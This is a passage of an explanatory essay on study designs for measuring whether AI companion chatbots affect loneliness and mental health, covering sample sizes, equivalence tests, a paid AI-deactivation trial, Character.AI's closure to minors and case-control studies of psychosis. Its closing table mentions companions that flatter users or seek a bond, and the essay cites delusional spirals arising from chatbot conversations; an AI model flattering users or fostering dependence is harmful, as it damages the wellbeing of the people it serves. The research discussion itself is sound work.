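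Those numbers are enough to compare the effects of two media. It takes more people to test whether a medium amplifies a message. Suppose that Mara either urges participants to call a friend or talks about her garden, and that she does so either on video or in a chat. This is a two-by-two design with four groups. The amplification is the effect of the message in the chat minus its effect on video. Each of the four averages has its own sampling error, so this difference between two differences has twice the variance of a single one. Every group must therefore be twice as large:

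people in all four groups = 4 × 2 × 15.7 / δ² = 125.6 / δ²

Here δ is the change in the effect, in standard deviations.

| What researchers want to detect | 0.1 SD | 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two groups | 3,140 people in all | 12,560 people in all |
| Change in an effect (two-by-two design) | 12,560 people in all | 50,240 people in all |

Measuring loneliness at the start can greatly reduce these numbers. If scores before and after the trial correlate at ρ, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.7, the 12,560 people become about 6,400. A correlation as high as the 0.88 coefficient in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues would reduce the sample to about 2,800. People's scores change more over a year, so the reduction would be smaller.

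Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 people for their persuasion experiments, so a sample of 50,000 is possible. But most of their participants had a single short session, and keeping that many people in a trial for a month would cost far more.

### Agreeing in advance on what is too small to matter

A large trial can still end in an argument if the two sides disagree about what its result means. Before it starts, they could agree on a smallest effect of interest, such as 0.10 SD on a loneliness scale. They would then run an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rules out every effect at least that large. The usual version calculates a 90% confidence interval,

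estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

and counts the two media as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. An ordinary null result does not show this.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how the choice of threshold affects the conclusion. Recalculated from their published figures, the 90% interval for the difference between warm and cold chatbots is about −0.04 to 0.04 SD for emotional health and −0.01 to 0.09 SD for social health. With a threshold of 0.10 SD, both differences count as too small to matter, but with 0.05 SD, only the difference in emotional health does. People who discussed emotional topics had worse emotional health than people who debated policy, with an interval of about −0.10 to −0.02 SD. That difference is statistically significant, but it would also count as too small to matter with a threshold of 0.12 SD.

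An equivalence test needs slightly more people than an ordinary one. If companions and video truly have the same effect, a trial needs about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that their effects differ by less than 0.10 SD. If the true difference is 0.05 SD, the trial needs about 4,950 per group.

The hard part is agreeing on the threshold, as the dispute over violent games showed. Lacko and colleagues complain that the General Aggression Model gives no criterion for practical significance. They also say that Teng and Bushman treated some effects that supported the model as meaningful but called larger effects that contradicted it small. Setting a threshold beforehand would have prevented such inconsistency.

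The two sides might find it easier to agree on consequences than on standard deviations. If 5% of people are lonely enough to need help, a rise of 0.09 SD in loneliness across the population would bring that to 6%, or one more person in every hundred. If both sides thought this increase mattered, they could use 0.09 SD as the threshold. It would apply only to the average effect, not to rare harms.

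### Encouraging people to use companions less

Researchers can't easily turn a volunteer into a heavy user, but they can change how much existing users talk to their companions. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose half of a group of users and give them a reason to cut down, such as a daily reminder or a small payment. Usage logs show how far they did so, and

effect of a daily hour = difference in loneliness / difference in daily hours

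If the encouraged users spend half an hour less a day with their companions than the control group and end up 0.03 SD less lonely, the estimated effect of an hour a day is a 0.06 SD increase in loneliness. Someone whose partner has just left is equally likely to be in either group, so breakups don't bias the estimate as they can in a survey.

The calculation assumes that the encouragement affects loneliness only through companion use. A reminder that suggested calling a friend instead would break this assumption. Weak encouragement also requires a much larger sample. If it changes the behavior of only a quarter of users, an effect of 0.1 SD on those users becomes an average difference of 0.025 SD between the groups, and the trial needs 16 times as many people, about 25,000 per group.

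A stronger incentive solves part of this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 US users of ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. The bonus for complying was $80 for the 14-day group and $5.71 for the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had complied fully.

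Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028, implying a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19). The group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. This is the best experimental evidence so far that AI use can make people lonelier, but it is weak evidence about companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, which are conversations that a cookbook or a search engine might also displace.

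The trial had other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they corrected for the uneven dropout, but the correction relies on assumptions about the people who left.

The follow-up shows why researchers need usage logs. Two weeks after the trial ended, people in the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the others did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent.

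Researchers could use the same method to compare companions with older media, paying some people to give up their companion, some to give up video streaming and some to give up neither. They should choose people who spent similar amounts of time on both. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier trials in which people who left social media spent more time with others offline and felt better. If giving up streaming reduced loneliness as much as giving up a companion, the cause would more likely be the time companions take up than anything special about a chatbot. People very attached to a companion might refuse the money, though, and those who accepted might grieve for the companion during the trial.

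Asking teenagers to use a companion less is easier to justify than assigning them to use one designed to form a bond with them. But researchers usually need a parent's permission, and the teenagers who most need studying may not want their parents to know they use a companion. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes the psychologist Mitch Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 US middle schoolers. He told NPR that the students used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

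### When Character.AI closed its chats to minors

Companies sometimes make changes that ethics committees would not let researchers impose. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a study of young people on Character.AI, notes that the company stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters from November 25, 2025. This is a natural experiment because 17-year-olds lost access to these conversations while 18-year-olds kept it, and the cause was a company policy rather than anything in an individual teenager's life.

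Researchers could compare the change in each age group. If loneliness fell by 0.05 SD among 17-year-old users after the closure but rose by 0.02 SD among 18-year-old users, they would estimate that the closure had reduced loneliness by 0.07 SD. Unlike most trials, this study would cover minors, a commercial product and people who had chosen to use it, some of them for hours a day.

The estimate could be wrong for several reasons. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), minors could easily get around the age limit by giving a false age. Others may have moved to another chatbot, and either response would make the closure's effect look smaller. Losing a favorite character can also be upsetting, as the Replika update showed, so a rise in distress in December would not mean that the chatbots had been good for people. Many 18-year-olds were in their last year of school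 or had just left it, which could also change how lonely they were.

Researchers can check for some of these problems by using an outcome the treatment cannot have affected, as Hunter and colleagues describe. In air pollution research, one such outcome is the number of deaths on the day before the pollution. For the closure, it could be loneliness in October 2025. If the gap between the age groups was already changing then, something other than the closure was responsible.

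Surveys of all teenagers would be of little use, because few of them rely on chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for that purpose. If a closure affected 2.7% of teenagers and changed their loneliness by 0.3 SD, the average would move by

0.027 × 0.3 ≈ 0.008 SD

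Detecting that would take about 240,000 people per group. Researchers would instead need a survey that identified Character.AI users and measured their loneliness before the closure. Nobody appears to have published a study of the closure's effects yet.

ChatGPT for Teens might provide a second natural experiment, since OpenAI promised a less friend-like chatbot from a known date. But the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some promised protections failed and some results got worse, so researchers would first have to show that the chatbot had become less like a friend. The launch also came just before a new school year, when teenagers' social lives change anyway.

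### Studying rare harms from the cases backward

Rare outcomes such as psychosis call for a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have the illness with that of similar people who don't. Suppose that 60 of 500 young adults with a first episode of psychosis had used a companion daily in the previous year, compared with 35 of 500 others matched on age, sex and neighborhood. The odds ratio is

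(60 / 440) / (35 / 465) ≈ 1.8

with a confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.8. Because psychosis is rare, this would mean that daily users had a little under twice the risk of other people. If researchers asked the same 1,000 people about video games and television, they could also test whether the link with companions was any stronger.

The result could still be misleading. People often withdraw from friends in the months before a first episode, and this may lead some to start talking to a chatbot. Families also search their memories for a cause after a breakdown, so they may remember chatbot use that other families have forgotten. Dated logs would help with both problems by showing how much people used a companion and whether they started before the first symptoms.

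A registry can supply the cases, because it records everyone in a region who develops the illness, whether or not anybody suspects a chatbot. The largest existing collection instead relies on people to submit their own cases or those of relatives, so it can't show how common delusional spirals are. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organization, runs this collection and has gathered almost 450 stories from 31 countries (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*).

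It can still help researchers ask better questions. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. If researchers asked patients only whether they had used a chatbot for emotional support, they might miss most of the relevant use. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker quoted by Mills Rodrigo, wants clinicians to ask every patient about AI, which would also make a registry much easier to build.

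Companies hold most of the usage logs, which can be used in randomized experiments. For example, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned a chatbot platform's users a relational or non-relational persona and used the platform's records to count each person's sessions and exchanges. But usage records don't measure loneliness, and a company can decide which results to release.

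Logs can also outlast the company that promised to protect them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a $10 million offer for the app and users' chat histories, among other assets. The offer depends on being able to transfer the records without asking users for consent again. Those histories would help researchers study the 2025 closure, but the teenagers who wrote them never agreed to that either. A safer method is to ask participants to download and donate their own data, although people with something to hide may refuse.

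### Opponents working together

Teng and Bushman reanalyzed the Czech data on violent games, and Lacko and colleagues replied, but neither team changed its mind. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents instead design a study together before collecting any data. A supporter of the feedback-loop theory and a skeptic such as Ferguson could run the trial with Mara this way. They would agree on the measures, and each would write down the effect they expected in every group and the result that would change their mind. A researcher from neither side could analyze the data.

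Such projects are slow, and the partners may settle on a compromise that tests neither theory well. Researchers whose prediction fails can still blame the design, though that would be harder to do in public after approving it. Few researchers have yet spent their whole careers defending a position on companions, as some have on violent games.

Even a jointly designed study leaves room for choice in the analysis. Researchers might have two loneliness scales, three measures of use, two sets of control variables and three ways of handling people who drop out. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 reasonable analyses. They can run and publish all 36 instead of choosing one. If 34 of them find that companions increase loneliness by about the same amount, the result does not depend on a convenient choice. If only five do, readers can see which choices produced that result.

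In their reply, Lacko and colleagues similarly recalculated about 105 effects with different scores for violent play and counted how often statistical significance changed. It changed for four or five effects with each of three correctly computed alternative scores, and for nine with the score that Teng and Bushman used.

Publishing every analysis can't correct a flaw that they all share. If loneliness leads people to use companions more, all 36 analyses of a survey may show the same misleading association. The two sides may also disagree about which analyses are reasonable, so they should agree on the list before they see the results.

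### What is under way

On October 19 and 20, 2026, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new US nonprofit, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported for NPR that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. According to SmarterArticles, participants agreed on seven urgent areas of research:

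- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotion and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- information and belief
- child development

The seven do not include comparison with older media, though researchers could add it to any of them. The plan's shared research infrastructure is more promising. Few laboratories could recruit 12,000 people for a month, but dozens of universities using the same questionnaires and software could do it together. The coalition also plans a literature review that it will update as new studies appear.

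The coalition has close ties to campaigners. Its founding partners include Fairplay for Kids and the Center for Humane Technology, and its literature review is, in a line quoted by SmarterArticles, "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". At the conference, an official of the Future of Life Institute, another partner, declared a public health emergency. The urgency may be justified, and campaigners can help researchers find families and obtain data. But the coalition intends to coordinate funding opportunities and public relations support, and Markey and Ferguson blame such incentives for distorting research during earlier panics. Joint studies with skeptics would make the coalition's findings more convincing.

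According to SmarterArticles, Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors called for comparative trials and standardized safety tests of AI in mental health care in a July 2026 position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Those trials would not necessarily include a film or a game as a comparison.

### What each view predicts

Supporters of the three views have rarely made numerical predictions. The predictions below follow from their arguments, with 0.10 SD as the smallest effect of interest. The view that companions differ in kind allows for larger benefits as well as larger harms.

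| Design | Companions are the latest media scare | Companions differ in kind | Harm falls on a few users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion or video for four weeks | Average difference within 0.10 SD | Average difference above 0.10 SD, growing from week to week | Average within 0.10 SD, but a large difference in a vulnerable group named in advance |
| Chatbot or yoked reading | No difference that matters | Larger effect for those who take part | Larger effect only in the vulnerable group |
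| Same message by video or chat | Equally influential in both | More influential in the chat | More influential in the chat mainly for vulnerable people |
| Paid break from a companion or from streaming | Similar, small changes | Larger change after giving up the companion | Little change for most people and a large one for a few |
| Character.AI's closure to minors | Little lasting change among former users | Lasting change among those who did not switch to another chatbot | Little average change, but fewer severe crises among former heavy users |
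| Case-control study of psychosis | No link, or one no stronger than for games | A link clearly stronger than for games | A clear link, which may be no stronger than for games |
| All reasonable analyses of long-term surveys | Association shrinks toward zero as measures improve | Association persists, and is larger for companions that flatter users or seek a bond | Small average association, but a strong one that recurs in the same vulnerable group |
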